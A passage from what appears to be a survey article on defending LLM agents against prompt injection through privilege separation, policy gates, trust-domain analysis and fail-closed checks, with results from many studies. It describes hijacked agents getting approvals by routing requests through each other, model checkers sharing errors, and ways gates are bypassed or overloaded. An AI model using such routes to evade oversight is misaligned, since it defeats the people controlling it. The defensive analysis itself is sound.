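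The study isn't a security evaluation, and it has no measured single-domain baseline. Xi recovered a version of the software from before the redesign, but the persona didn't affect the fixed procedure in that version either, because nobody had connected them. So the redesign turned an accidental separation into a written rule, but the study can't show that it reduced contamination. The study also doesn't test whether the people who approve promotions would notice a false note. The bridge took less than 0.2% of the running time, not counting the wait for human approval.

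### Which controls stop spread between agents

If several agents share memory, one false note can reach all of them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) compares four deployments by reasoning about possible routes of contamination, without testing them. The controls are external, so they don't depend on the model following instructions.

| Deployment | External controls | Routes for spread between agents |
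|---|---|---|
| Local chat model | No tools, network access or notes kept between sessions | None, unless a person passes the text on |
| Isolated agent with tools | Sandbox, start-up files that the agent can't change, no outside connections or messages to other agents | Cut |
| Networked agents with shared memory | None of these, and the agents share credentials | Open |
| Hardened network | Signed software, checks on writing to memory, messages in fixed formats, minimal permissions, protected backups | Each cut in at least two places |

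A policy gate alone can miss contamination because it blocks only forbidden actions, and an agent can spread contamination without taking one. Matsuoka cites an experiment in which a filter blocked a harmful command but the agent still saved the attacker's text and passed it to other agents. In the same experiment, a disposable sandbox stopped the whole attack chain because the agent couldn't change its permanent start-up files.

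Loops between groups of agents also matter. In an example with invented numbers, each contaminated networked agent contaminates 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 more isolated ones on average. Each contaminated isolated agent contaminates 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 isolated ones. Neither group could sustain the spread alone, since 0.75 and 0.45 are both below 1. Together they can, because the condition for growth is

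(0.40 × 0.55) > (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.45),

and 0.22 is greater than 0.1375. In the long run, each round of contamination is about 1.09 times the size of the last. Matsuoka then assumes that isolating messages, quarantining imported notes, locking saved state and removing contaminated agents faster would lower all four averages. With the new values the factor falls to 0.38, and the spread dies out even though none of the averages is zero.

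## Whether separated parts hold independent authority

Suppose the email assistant's reader, planner, policy gate and payer are four programs that one company hosts and updates. The separation still protects the owner from a malicious email, because hijacking the planner doesn't let the sender change the gate. But someone who breaks into the company's update system can replace all four programs, so the separation doesn't protect her from that attack. The number of programs is four in both cases, so it doesn't measure how well she is protected.

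Approvals have the same weakness. If a payment needs approval from two managers, an administrator who can reset both their passwords can approve it alone.

### Agents that approve one another's requests

Organisations commonly don't let people approve their own requests. Jing quotes an industry analysis warning that agents can get round this rule "by routing through each other". For example, a hijacked agent that wants a refund can ask a second agent to file the request, then approve it. The records list two agents, although only one made a decision. Jing didn't test how often this would work.

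*ContextNest* (2026), a design for controlling which documents agents may rely on, requires a document's author and approver to be different. It enforces this in the interface that changes a document's status, so a faulty client program can't skip the rule. But the rule only compares identities, so it would accept two agents with the same administrator, or an author who had copied text supplied by the approver. Counting agents under common control as one approver would address the shared administrator, and recording who first asked for the change would expose the copying.

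### Working out who can cause an action

In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) offer a method for finding out which parties can cause a particular action. It relies on four terms:

- The *protected action* is one specific consequential change, such as posting a particular transfer to a bank's ledger. Approving the transfer is a separate event, because another component may still refuse it.
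- A *trust domain* is a set of components that share an administrator, keys, an update route or a likely compromise. Programs on two machines belong to one domain if the same administrator can rewrite both. A single device can contain two domains if different parties control the code, keys and updates of its parts.
- A *sufficient coalition* is a set of trust domains that can make the action happen without a decision from anyone outside the set.
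- A *minimal sufficient coalition* is one that would stop being sufficient if it lost any of its members.

The analyst lists every route to the action and the commands, approvals, keys and working components each route needs. The analyst then replaces each requirement with the domain that controls it and removes duplicates, so three approvals from accounts that share one recovery system count as one domain.

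In symbols, let *a* be the action, *w* a route to it, and Req(w) the set of domains that the route requires. A coalition X has execution authority over *a*, written EA(X, a), if it includes every domain that at least one route requires:

EA(X, a) ⇔ some feasible route w to a has Req(w) ⊆ X.

The minimal sufficient coalitions are the requirement sets that have no smaller requirement set inside them:

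M(a) = min⊆ {Req(w) : w is a feasible route to a}.

If one of these sets has a single member, that domain can cause the action alone.

### Update, recovery and override powers

Some routes involve changing the system before using it. Wu and colleagues describe an appliance that signs messages with a secret key. Domain C prepares the command, while domain B controls the ordinary signer and a boundary that can refuse the command. Domain A has no part in normal signing, but it can install maintenance firmware and sign through that. The normal route requires {C, B} and the maintenance route requires {A}, so both are minimal sufficient coalitions. An analyst who listed only the normal steps would miss that domain A can sign alone.

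Password recovery, key replacement and emergency overrides can have the same effect. Designers have good reasons to include them, since a device that nobody can update keeps its bugs, and an owner without a recovery option can lose access permanently. Wu and colleagues accept that availability can justify concentrating authority.

### The same components in one domain or two

Their clearest comparison is between two versions of a system in which an AI agent makes a bank transfer. Both have the same four components: the agent, a policy service, a boundary that can refuse the transfer, and an interface that posts it to the ledger.

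| | Shared control | Independent boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Domain A controls | All four components, with their credentials, updates and recovery | The agent and the policy service |
| Domain B controls | No component | The boundary, its rules, the ledger interface, and their updates and recovery |
| Domains required | {A} | {A, B} |

With the independent boundary, A can propose and authorise a transfer but can't post it unless B accepts. B can post transfers but can't supply a valid request. Wu and colleagues stipulate who controls what and assume that no other route exists, so the comparison shows that the method can tell the two versions apart but isn't evidence that real systems have independent boundaries.

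Even a boundary in a separate domain adds little if it accepts every request it receives. Wu and colleagues also check whether another party can change the boundary's rules, supply everything it needs for acceptance, switch it off or bypass it. In one example, a hardware module signs a message if it receives valid credentials and approvals, all of which the client controls. The action still requires both domains because the module has to produce the signature, but the module does not independently restrict the client. Adding a condition that the module's operator controls would fix this without changing the coalition of domains that the action requires.

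*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) applies similar reasoning to checks on agents. Its checks may use only facts that the infrastructure records and the agent can't write. A check that relies on the agent's own statement that it had permission doesn't independently confirm that permission.

### The email assistant's trust domains

For the email assistant, the protected action is a payment made with the assistant's bank token to account 5512, which isn't on the owner's list. C is the company that runs the assistant, and O is the assistant's owner. We assume the bank processes any order made with the token.

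If the company controls all four components, the payment can be made in two main ways. The owner can add the account to her list and request the payment, which requires {C, O}, or the company can release an update that removes the check, which requires only {C}. The only minimal sufficient coalition is therefore {C}.

Now suppose she moves the gate, the payee list, the payer and the bank token to a device at home, and decides when to install updates. The company still runs the reader and planner, so it can propose the payment but can't complete it. She can make the payment alone because she controls the device and the token. The components are the same, but the minimal sufficient coalition has changed from {C} to {O}. This is an improvement because the person who can spend the money alone is now its owner, but the coalition still has one member, so the size of a coalition doesn't measure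 safety.

Either of two conveniences would make {C} sufficient again, alongside {O}. If the device installs the company's updates automatically, the company can replace the gate again. If the device sends password-reset links by email, the company can request one and open it, because it runs the program that reads her mail.

The person sending the malicious email is a different threat. The planner counts as its own domain against that attacker, even if the company controls everything, as long as a hijacked component can't release updates or use a reset link.

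The same analysis applies to the auditor's log. A company that can delete entries and decide which version is official can make a payment and hide it. Wu and colleagues assess control of the log separately from control of the payment gate, because a company that has no power over one may still control the other.

### Five required domains reduced to three

Wu and colleagues also apply the method to a signing device made by their own employer, Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology. Normally, a Linux computer (L) prepares a command, and the user (U) and an online service (S) each sign it. The Arbiter (A) then checks both signatures, and a security module (X) produces the final signature. If a different party controls each part, the normal route requires all five parties, {L, U, S, A, X}.

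The Arbiter checks signatures against stored certificates, which the Linux computer can replace. Wu and colleagues found no separate approval for that replacement. By replacing the certificates, the Linux computer can impersonate both the user and the online service, so the required set shrinks to {L, A, X}.

The Arbiter still checks every command on this route. Wu and colleagues point out that the Linux computer can't complete the signing alone, because the Arbiter and the security module also have to operate. But the three remaining domains don't make three independent decisions, because the Linux computer can supply everything the Arbiter requires. An attacker who controls that computer can therefore get the Arbiter's approval without breaking into it.

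This result comes from one snapshot of the source code and design documents, not from a test of a shipped device. It also assumes that separate parties control the Arbiter and the security module, which the documents don't establish. The analysis does not determine whether physical or maintenance access would let someone bypass the Arbiter.

### Limits of the method

The list of coalitions is only as complete as the list of powers it is built from. The method can't discover a forgotten debugging interface that can add a route, or an overlooked administrator who can merge two domains. Analysts may also disagree about where one domain ends, for instance when two components share hardware.

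Wu and colleagues state that the method doesn't certify a product or prove that its code is correct. They didn't record how long their analyses took, so they can't say whether the method is practical for large systems. The paper is a preprint and hasn't been peer reviewed. The company that makes the signing device funded the work and employs all three authors. Other researchers can't yet check the device analysis because its source material isn't public. Readers can check the definitions and small examples by hand, since these don't depend on that material.

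The method also doesn't cover collusion or common causes of failure. Two components can belong to different domains and still make the same mistake.

### Shared mistakes of planner and checker

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes how an agent can misunderstand a specification, then write a program and tests that share the misunderstanding, so the program passes. A second agent can write better tests only if it doesn't absorb the misunderstanding from the first agent's code or notes. If both agents use the same model, they may make the same mistake even without sharing notes. The paper leaves open whether separate contexts are enough.

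In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that six small open-weight models were all more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, even in a fresh context. The models answered questions about medical images, and each judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had produced them. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher for a model's own errors. Hiding the original answer didn't prevent this, because a model that answered the question again repeated the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases. Medical images are a hard test, and models accepted fewer wrong answers about general images.

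Jin and colleagues got better results from a narrower check, in which the model looked for one visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also rejected 12.1% of the correct ones. A checker for an agent's actions could face the same trade-off and block legitimate work to catch more errors.

A model from another company may not be an independent checker either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models agreed on errors more often when they came from the same company, but more accurate models also agreed more often, regardless of which company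 made them.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. They estimated how many independent judges a group of n was worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. A group of ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4.

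Suppose one such model makes a decision and another checks it, and each is wrong with probability p = 8%. The chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

Suppose one model checks another, and each is wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong 0.64% of the time, and the checker would miss 8% of the first model's mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong about 4.8% of the time, and the checker would miss about 60% of those mistakes. This is only an illustration, because judging written responses isn't the same task as approving an agent's actions.

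Hossain and colleagues found much less correlation, 0.07, between the leading models and the small open ones. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time when comparing responses directly, and a checker that inaccurate would probably refuse many legitimate actions. A different type of judge may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and general language models also made correlated errors.

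A policy gate made of ordinary code doesn't share the planner's training data, so it is less likely to make the same mistakes. But two pieces of code can share a defect. In *Beyond Policy Engines*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), from the same company as the authority method, tested a gate against a separately implemented reference checker. A later review found that both could approve a payment request with a required field missing, a case the original 72 scenarios didn't include.

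Components that share no code or training can still fail together if they rely on the same information. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged explicit tool errors in 91% of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59%. If the email assistant's reader enters a believable but wrong amount, the planner and the gate both receive that amount. To detect the mistake, the gate would need another source, such as the balance in the electricity company's customer portal.

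## The three designs tested side by side

Most of the studies described so far compare a defended agent with an undefended one, and each uses its own attacks and tasks. Their results therefore can't show whether a hardened or a separated agent would do better at the same job. No published experiment appears to test all three designs against the same faults and report unauthorised actions, contamination and availability together, although a few come close.

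One reason is that researchers rarely test different kinds of defence against each other. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) sorted 39 papers into 17 categories. Five papers cover isolation, mostly sandboxes, and six cover access control, meaning rules about which actions an agent may take. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare the two on a shared benchmark. Jing has since tested a policy gate with and without an operating-system sandbox on the same cases, but has not tested the sandbox alone.

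Rashidi also points out that the attacks differ in strength. The automated tool ShellSieve found that 69.0% to 98.6% of 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. None of the isolation papers retested its defence under those conditions.

The researchers below use their own names for the systems they compare. Classifying them as unified, hardened or separated is therefore an interpretation, based on what the component that reads untrusted material can do on its own.

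### A three-way test with scripted requests

Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, come closest to a direct comparison. They built three versions of a prototype for financial transactions:

- *Direct agent* (unified): the agent can reach the component that executes transactions without an independent check.
- *Prompt policy* (hardened): the software layer that runs the agent also performs some common checks before execution.
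- *Authority–Inference Separation*, or AIS (separated): a separate control service checks each typed request and issues a signed, single-use token for exactly that request. The executing component checks the token again.

All three designs received the same 48 scripted cases, 12 in each of four areas of finance. Each set of 12 had two legitimate requests, nine attacks and one case in which a service wasn't delivered. The attacks included excessive amounts, expired mandates, missing approvals and prompt injection.

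| | Direct agent | Prompt policy | AIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks accepted | 36 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Legitimate requests accepted | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The tests used no language model, so these rates do not estimate how often an attack would succeed. Gong and colleagues say that rates of exactly zero or one are expected when a mechanism is either mandatory or absent.

The 20 attacks that the prompt-policy version accepted also seem to follow from its design. It doesn't record which version of the policy it applied, catch changes made after its check, or prevent an approval from being reused. Those omissions would let through outdated policies, replayed requests, changed recipients and changed payment routes, which account for 16 of the 20 attacks, four of each. The test therefore can't separate what AIS gained by moving the checks out of the agent's layer from what it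 gained by having more checks.

The availability result is weak evidence too. Eight clear-cut requests are unlikely to expose a false denial. Even if they were a random sample, the true false-denial rate could be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. The study does not measure contamination.

### The OpenClaw experiment

In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested all three designs with GPT-5 mini. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for agents that use many tools. The agent had to summarise emails or answer questions about them, and the attacker's text was meant to make it send an unauthorised email.

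The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge that had collected 461,640 submissions. Cheng and Tsao kept 41,173 that had succeeded in its first phase, then removed duplicates, which left 22,899. They tried these on a single GPT-5 mini agent with no added defences, and 649 succeeded (2.83%). Only those 649 went on to the main experiment, which had four configurations:

- One agent read the email and could send messages. This is the unified design.
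- One agent did the same but had to put the email's content into a form with fields for the sender, subject, summary and action items. This is a hardened design.
- A reader agent could only store a summary, while an actor agent could send messages but never received the original email. This is a separated design.
- The two agents also used the form.

The table gives the number of successful attacks in each configuration.

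| Task | Single agent | Single agent with form | Two agents | Two agents with form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise 2 emails | 149 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Summarise 10 emails | 211 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer from a search of emails | 116 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, but the attacker wants budget figures | 173 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 649 (100%) | 92 (14.18%) | 2 (0.31%) | 0 |

The difference between 92 and 2 is good evidence that splitting the agent did more than the form did. The difference between 2 and 0 could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that the form adds anything once the agents are separate.

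The single agent's rate is 100% because Cheng and Tsao kept only the attacks that had succeeded against it. A model's output varies between runs, so some of the 649 attacks would probably have failed if repeated against the same agent. This exaggerates the benefit of every defence, but it can't explain why the split did so much better than the form.

The selection also leaves out 22,250 attacks that failed against the single agent. Cheng and Tsao divide the 92 attacks that succeeded against the form alone and the 2 that succeeded against the split alone by the full set of 22,899, which gives estimated success rates of 0.40% and 0.009%. These estimates assume that none of the omitted attacks would have worked against the new configurations. That's plausible for most of them, but nobody checked.

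The omitted attacks also matter for the case for hardening, because they had all succeeded in the original challenge, which used the older models Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o mini, but a newer model on a different platform resisted them without any added defence. The split then stopped 647 of the 649 remaining attacks. As in Jing's study, the order of the defences affects how much credit each appears to deserve, and nobody tested the split with the older models.

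None of the 649 attacks was designed to survive being summarized and passed between agents. None succeeded against the full system, so if future attacks resemble these, the true success rate is below about 0.5%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who knew about the reader agent could write a quite different attack.

In the full system, an estimated 63.7% of the injections, or about 413, leaked into the reader's summaries, but none made the actor send an unauthorised message. A pattern-matching program checked the summaries for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common injection phrases, and recorded matches without blocking them. If the 63.7% came from this program, the figure may include harmless text and miss reworded instructions.

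Cheng and Tsao's experiment supports a large reduction in unauthorised actions, but they didn't measure whether the agents completed their legitimate work. Summarising email doesn't require sending any, so an actor whose send function was broken would also have scored zero. If the pattern-matching program blocked what it flagged, it might also refuse ordinary emails that contain an address.

### A Petri-net simulation

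*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) measures completed tasks, though in a simulation. To release software, the agent writes a patch, runs tests and a security scan, asks a person for approval and deploys the result. An injected instruction tells it to deploy immediately.

Their policy gate keeps track of the work with a Petri net, a model made of places that hold marks and transitions that move them. A mark can stand for an approval. Deploying is a transition that uses up one approval, so it can't happen when there is none. In numbers,

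unspent approvals = initial approvals + approvals given − deployments ≥ 0.

The gate admits a proposal u under this rule:

Admit(u) = 1 ⇔ [α(u, M) = t ≠ ⊥] ∧ [V(u, t, M) = 1] ∧ [t ∈ En(M)] ∧ [t ∈ S(M)].

M is the current arrangement of marks, and the four brackets are four checks:

1. The gate can match the proposal to a known transition t. The symbol ⊥ means that it found no match.
2. A validator V accepts the details, such as a recipient on an approved list.
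3. The marks that t needs are present.
4. A supervisor S permits t. It refuses steps that could lead to a forbidden state, or to one from which the task can't finish.

If nobody has approved the release, a request to deploy it fails the third check, whatever the injected text says.

Gu and Zhu compared this gate with an unguarded agent and with a classifier that misses either 10% or 30% of injected proposals. The unguarded agent is a unified design, and the agent with the gate is a separated one. The classifier is closest to a hardened design because it blocks only the proposals it identifies as injections.

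Gu and Zhu replaced the language model with a script that normally proposed the correct next step. It proposed a step two places too early with probability 0.15 and followed the injected instruction with a probability they varied from 0 to 0.5. They ran 10,000 episodes at each setting.

The result without injections can be worked out by hand. The sequence ends with requesting a review, receiving approval and deploying. When the review request is due, the script has a 0.15 probability of skipping two steps ahead and deploying without approval. Early proposals at other points fail harmlessly. The unguarded agent should therefore make an unauthorised deployment in 15% of episodes and finish the other 85% properly. The classifier should do the same, since it has no injections to catch. Both curves do start at about 0.15. The gate refuses the early deployment because the sum above would be 0 +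 0 − 1 = −1.

As injections become more common, the classifier reduces unauthorised deployments but can't eliminate them. The gate allows no unauthorised deployments at any setting and completes every task. Besides the injections, it refuses about 1.5 legitimate but premature proposals per episode.

The comparison favours the gate in two ways. The test counts any deployment without approval as a failure, which is what the gate's rule forbids. It also counts early deployments against the classifier, which was never meant to detect them.

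### What a scripted agent leaves out

The script can't show how often a real model would follow the injected instruction. It also always continues correctly after a refusal, whereas a real model might give up or keep repeating the request. The scripted reviewer always approves, and no incident interrupts the release. A hijacked model could put a backdoor in the patch and send it through the proper steps, and the reviewer might miss it. Gu and Zhu say that the guarantee from the Petri net doesn't cover this. The guarantee also fails if the agent can reach the deployment service by another route.

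*Names Are Not Objects* (2026), which compares ways of confining a compromised coding agent, uses scripted requests to separate failures of enforcement from how reliably injections work. It assumes that the attacker controls the prompt, in which case training and instructions can't help, so it treats an agent defended only by its prompt as having no defence. A scripted test therefore shows what happens after a model is hijacked, but doesn't measure how much hardening the model reduces the chance of a hijack.

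Gu and Zhu also calculate what happens if the agent keeps asking after a refusal, where each attempt uses another model call. Suppose the agent asks to deploy too early 90% of the time when it has run the tests but not the security scan. A gate that allows the tests and the scan in either order causes about 4.4 extra refusals per release. A stricter gate that requires the scan first causes only about 1.2, because the agent can't finish the tests before the scan. The stricter gate causes fewer refusals whenever the probability of asking too early at that stage is above 43/60, or about 72%.

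They also found a release process that no gate could make both safe and useful. If a deployment goes live automatically once it has started, an incident can freeze releases after the gate can no longer refuse the deployment, so the only safe gate is one that refuses every deployment. Adding a separate "publish" step, which the gate can still refuse, makes safe releases possible.

### Merging two agents in BACGUARD

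*BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) reports what looks like evidence against separation. The system sits in front of a web application and blocks users from reaching data that isn't theirs. One language model, the detector, looks for requests that try to reach such data, and another, the arbiter, decides whether to block them.

In tests on one deliberately vulnerable application, a single-agent version blocked 83% of attacks and refused 7.9% of legitimate requests. A multi-agent version blocked every attack and refused 0.7% of legitimate requests. A hybrid that settled clear cases with fixed rules also blocked every attack, and it refused no legitimate requests.

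The single agent may have done worse because it had less information, so these figures don't establish that dividing the work helps. To test this, Ndebugre merged the hybrid's detector and arbiter into one agent and left everything else the same. The merged and unmerged versions each blocked all 14 attacks across six applications and refused no legitimate requests.

The test provides little evidence about privilege separation, because the merger didn't change who had authority. In both versions, BACGUARD stood outside the application and could block a request. The detector and arbiter were two stages of one judgement, so merging them could affect how well the system recognised an attack, but it didn't give a component exposed to an attacker any new power to act. It was like merging two models in the email assistant that both advise the policy gate. Giving the reader the bank token would be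 different, because it would give new power to a component that is exposed to an attacker.

The study also couldn't measure the effect on detection. The fixed rules settled every incoming request, so the hybrid never called the detector or arbiter in either version. It used a language model only to check one application's responses for leaked data, and the merger didn't affect that check. Ndebugre acknowledges that the contribution of splitting the two roles "could not be isolated". To isolate it, a test would need to include requests that the rules can't settle and give both versions the same facts.

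BACGUARD looks up who owns a record in the application's own database, so an attacker can't change the answer by claiming ownership in a request. When Ndebugre gave the same facts to a standard policy engine, the engine made the same decisions as BACGUARD on incoming requests. The quality of the gate's information mattered more here than the number of models consulted.

### Counting blocked attacks and completed work together

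Whether a separated design works at all can also depend on what information its gate has. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which each agent holds part of a protected record. If one agent contributes "12" and another "34", a third can join them into the access code 1234 and try to send it to someone who shouldn't have it.

Zhang and colleagues gave the same proposals to two versions of a review system that sits outside the agents. One version checked each message separately and let through 413 of 480 prohibited uses (86.0%). The other checked the messages together and let through none. Both allowed 459 of the 480 authorised uses. Because both versions are separated designs, knowing that a design is separated isn't enough to predict how many prohibited uses it will block.

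Their scoring method would improve most of the comparisons above. They pair each prohibited use with an authorised one from the same scenario and score

C = (1 − D) × A,

where D is 1 if the prohibited use happens and A is 1 if the authorised use succeeds. A system that refuses both gets zero, as does a system that permits both. In one test, a reviewer that looked only for sensitive types of data withheld most of the prohibited values but never scored a single point, because it failed to preserve the authorised value of the same type. Identifying the exact record and enforcing the decision in ordinary code raised the score to about 99%.

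These were constructed scenarios. When language models wrote the messages, the reviewer that read everything together still blocked all three prohibited attempts in 60 pairs of cases. However, only 15 of the 60 authorised uses succeeded. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low success rate to agents failing to reassemble the record or finish the task.

Dividing a record among more agents also made it harder to identify. With 15 agents holding parts, the reviewer couldn't identify the record in 19 of 168 cases, although every part was present. The system let proposals through when this happened. A fail-closed rule would have stopped them, along with any authorised uses that the reviewer couldn't identify.

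## What separation costs in availability

A separated design can fail to complete a legitimate request in four ways:

- *False denial*: the policy gate or a sandbox refuses an action that the user wanted.
- *Component failure*: one of the added parts, or the channel between two parts, stops working.
- *Delay*: the checks and messages take so long that the result arrives too late.
- *Waiting for approval*: the person who has to approve the action doesn't answer in time.

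Unified and hardened agents can have the same problems, but separation adds places for them to occur. When a component breaks, how much availability is lost depends on what the rest of the system does without it.

### Fail-closed and fail-open checks

If the email assistant's policy gate crashes, the payer can fail closed, refusing every payment until the gate works again, or fail open, making payments without the gate's approval. Failing open keeps the bills paid, but it also lets an attacker get past the gate by crashing it.

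Uchibeke's gate denies a request if its rules are unavailable or the agent's credentials have expired. *Faramesh* (2026), a similar design, denies an action if the component that makes the decision crashes or takes too long. If the network connection fails, the operator can have actions held for later instead of denied. Holding works for a task like paying an electricity bill, which the assistant can still do once the connection returns.

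Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, list four properties a control needs so that an agent can't get around it. Their "kernel" is a policy gate that runs as a separate program.

1. *Process separation.* The agent can't change the gate's code, settings or stored data.
2. *Enforcement on the only path.* The gate checks every consequential action before it happens, and the agent has no other route to the action.
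3. *Fail-closed behaviour at two levels.* The system denies a request if the gate is unreachable, returns an error or sends a reply with an invalid signature. The agent also won't start without a working gate, and it stops taking consequential actions if it loses the gate later.
4. *Signed evidence.* Every allowed action leaves a log entry that outsiders can verify, in a log signed with a key that the gate doesn't hold.

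The second and third properties reduce availability the most. Legitimate requests can't bypass a broken gate, and under the rule "no kernel, no agent", an agent that restarts during an outage can't even summarise an email.

Dobrin and Chmiel tested their kernel on a program that modifies its own components. Of 1,000 attempted modifications, the kernel refused all 704 that targeted the safety-critical core and allowed the 296 harmless ones. They then turned on the operator's kill switch, and the kernel refused another 300 modifications, 91 of them harmless. Their company makes the kernel, and they haven't yet commissioned an outside team to attack it.

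They also used an automated tool to prove that one function refuses requests whenever it should, for every combination of inputs. One of those inputs is the system's record of whether the gate is reachable, and they have not tested yet whether an overload could make that record wrong.

A fail-closed rule works only if the system detects that a check has failed. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) describe a component of their own product that was supposed to verify log entries but verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. Regularly testing it with an entry that should fail would have exposed the fault.

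### Turning a fail-closed check into a denial of service

An attacker who can't get a payment approved may still be able to stop all payments by overloading the gate. Dobrin and Chmiel don't try to prevent this. They call the result a "correctness-preserving outage", because the system refuses everything, so it allows nothing improper. Their design has a circuit breaker, which refuses all requests for a set period after repeated failures and then lets one through as a test. A brief overload can therefore stop work for that whole period.

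*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) measures the trade-off between security and availability in a system of five agents that process shop orders and produce signed records of their actions. An enforcement component uses the records to detect violations, and attackers tried to forge, omit or replay them.

| Attack on the records | Behaviour | Attacks that got through | Availability lost |
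|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Fail-closed | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Forgery | Fail-open | 18.4% | 0% |
| Omission | Fail-closed | 7.7% | 11.5% |
| Omission | Fail-open | 7.7% | 0% |
| Replay | Fail-closed | 0.9% | 2.1% |

Failing closed reduced availability somewhat but greatly improved security against forgery. It reduced availability more against omission, without stopping any additional attacks.

Pathak and Jain used fail-closed behaviour only for high-risk operations, which made up 18% of the total. If the 8.2% loss is a share of all operations, the forgery attack stopped almost half of the high-risk ones. The lower-risk operations, the other 82%, kept running, so an operator can limit the damage from this kind of attack by failing closed only where a mistake would be serious.

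Some systems reduce an agent's permissions when there is evidence that something is wrong with it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns of "authority-denial attacks", in which an attacker creates such evidence so that the system cancels pending actions. For example, a burst of fake electricity bills could make the email assistant suspend all payments. The paper suggests limiting a suspension to the tasks that the evidence affects, in this case payments to the electricity company. The system would then need to keep separate, protected records of the permissions for each task.

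Agents can also overload a check when no attacker is involved. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that people usually stop after a refusal, while an agent may keep retrying. If a system stored a new record for each refused attempt, one agent could fill its database, so their system keeps a single record for each type of action. A growing log causes the same problem more gradually. After Jing repaired the log, looking up a very old approval became about 30% slower in a long test with mixed work, which Jing says could allow denial of service.

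### Components in series

If every component has to work before a payment can go through, the components are in series. When they fail independently, the availability of the whole chain is the product of their individual availabilities:

A = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ.

If a payment needs three components that fail independently and each work 99.9% of the time, payments are available 0.999³, or about 99.7%, of the time. That's about 26 hours of downtime a year, compared with about 9 hours for one component. A gate that fails open is left out of this calculation because payments continue when it is down.

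If the three components run on one server and fail only when it does, availability returns to 99.9%. Sharing a server therefore improves a chain's availability, but it also lets one failure or one intruder affect every component.

False denials can matter far more than downtime. If f is the share of legitimate requests that the working system refuses, the share that succeeds is

A × (1 − f).

Jing's system refused 11.1% of ordinary tasks because the gate and the sandbox had different lists of permitted locations. If its three components in series are all up 99.7% of the time, the system can run about 88.6% of ordinary tasks (0.997 × 0.889). Perfectly reliable components would raise this to only 88.9%, so making the two lists match would probably help much more than buying better servers.

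The false-denial rate also depends on what a gate can do besides allow or deny. Pathak and Jain's system has five responses, including raising an alert and redirecting the operation. When they limited it to allowing or denying, false positives rose from 1.1% to 8.9% because the system had to deny borderline cases. Intermediate responses avoid those denials, but someone has to review the alerts.

### Choosing an approval rule

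An operator can keep payments running when one gate fails by adding a second gate that can also approve them. But an attacker then needs to compromise only one of the two. Requiring both gates to approve each payment makes the attack harder, but a failure of either one then blocks legitimate payments.

Suppose a rule needs at least k approvals from n independent approvers. If each approver has probability p of being in some state, the probability that at least k of them are in it is

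P(k, n, p) = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i approvers from n. Setting p to the chance that an approver is compromised gives the chance that an attacker can get approval. Setting p to the approver's availability gives the chance that a legitimate request can get it.

The table assumes that each approver is available 99.9% of the time and compromised with probability 1%.

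| Rule | Attacker can get approval | Approval is available | Time without approval per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 1% | 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 99.8% | 17.5 hours |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 99.9999% | 32 seconds |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 99.9997% | 95 seconds |

A two-of-three rule does better than a single approver on both measures, but it requires two more approvers. Requiring both of two approvers gives the lowest chance of a wrongful approval, but either one, if compromised, can block every payment. The chance that at least one of the two is compromised is 1.99%, so sabotage is easier than with a single approver. Under the two-of-three rule, one compromised approver can't block a payment while the other two are working.

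The benefit disappears if the approvers are in one trust domain. Suppose the 1% is the chance that an attacker compromises an administrator who controls all three approvers. Every rule in the table then has a 1% chance of compromise, because the attacker gets all three at once. If all three also run on one server that works 99.9% of the time, every rule has 99.9% availability, so the three approvers are no safer or more available than one.

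Even a small shared risk makes compromise much more likely. If each approver still has a 1% risk of compromise but a tenth of that risk comes from a shared administrator, the chance of compromise under the two-of-three rule rises from 0.03% to about 0.12%.

### Delay and the number of exchanges

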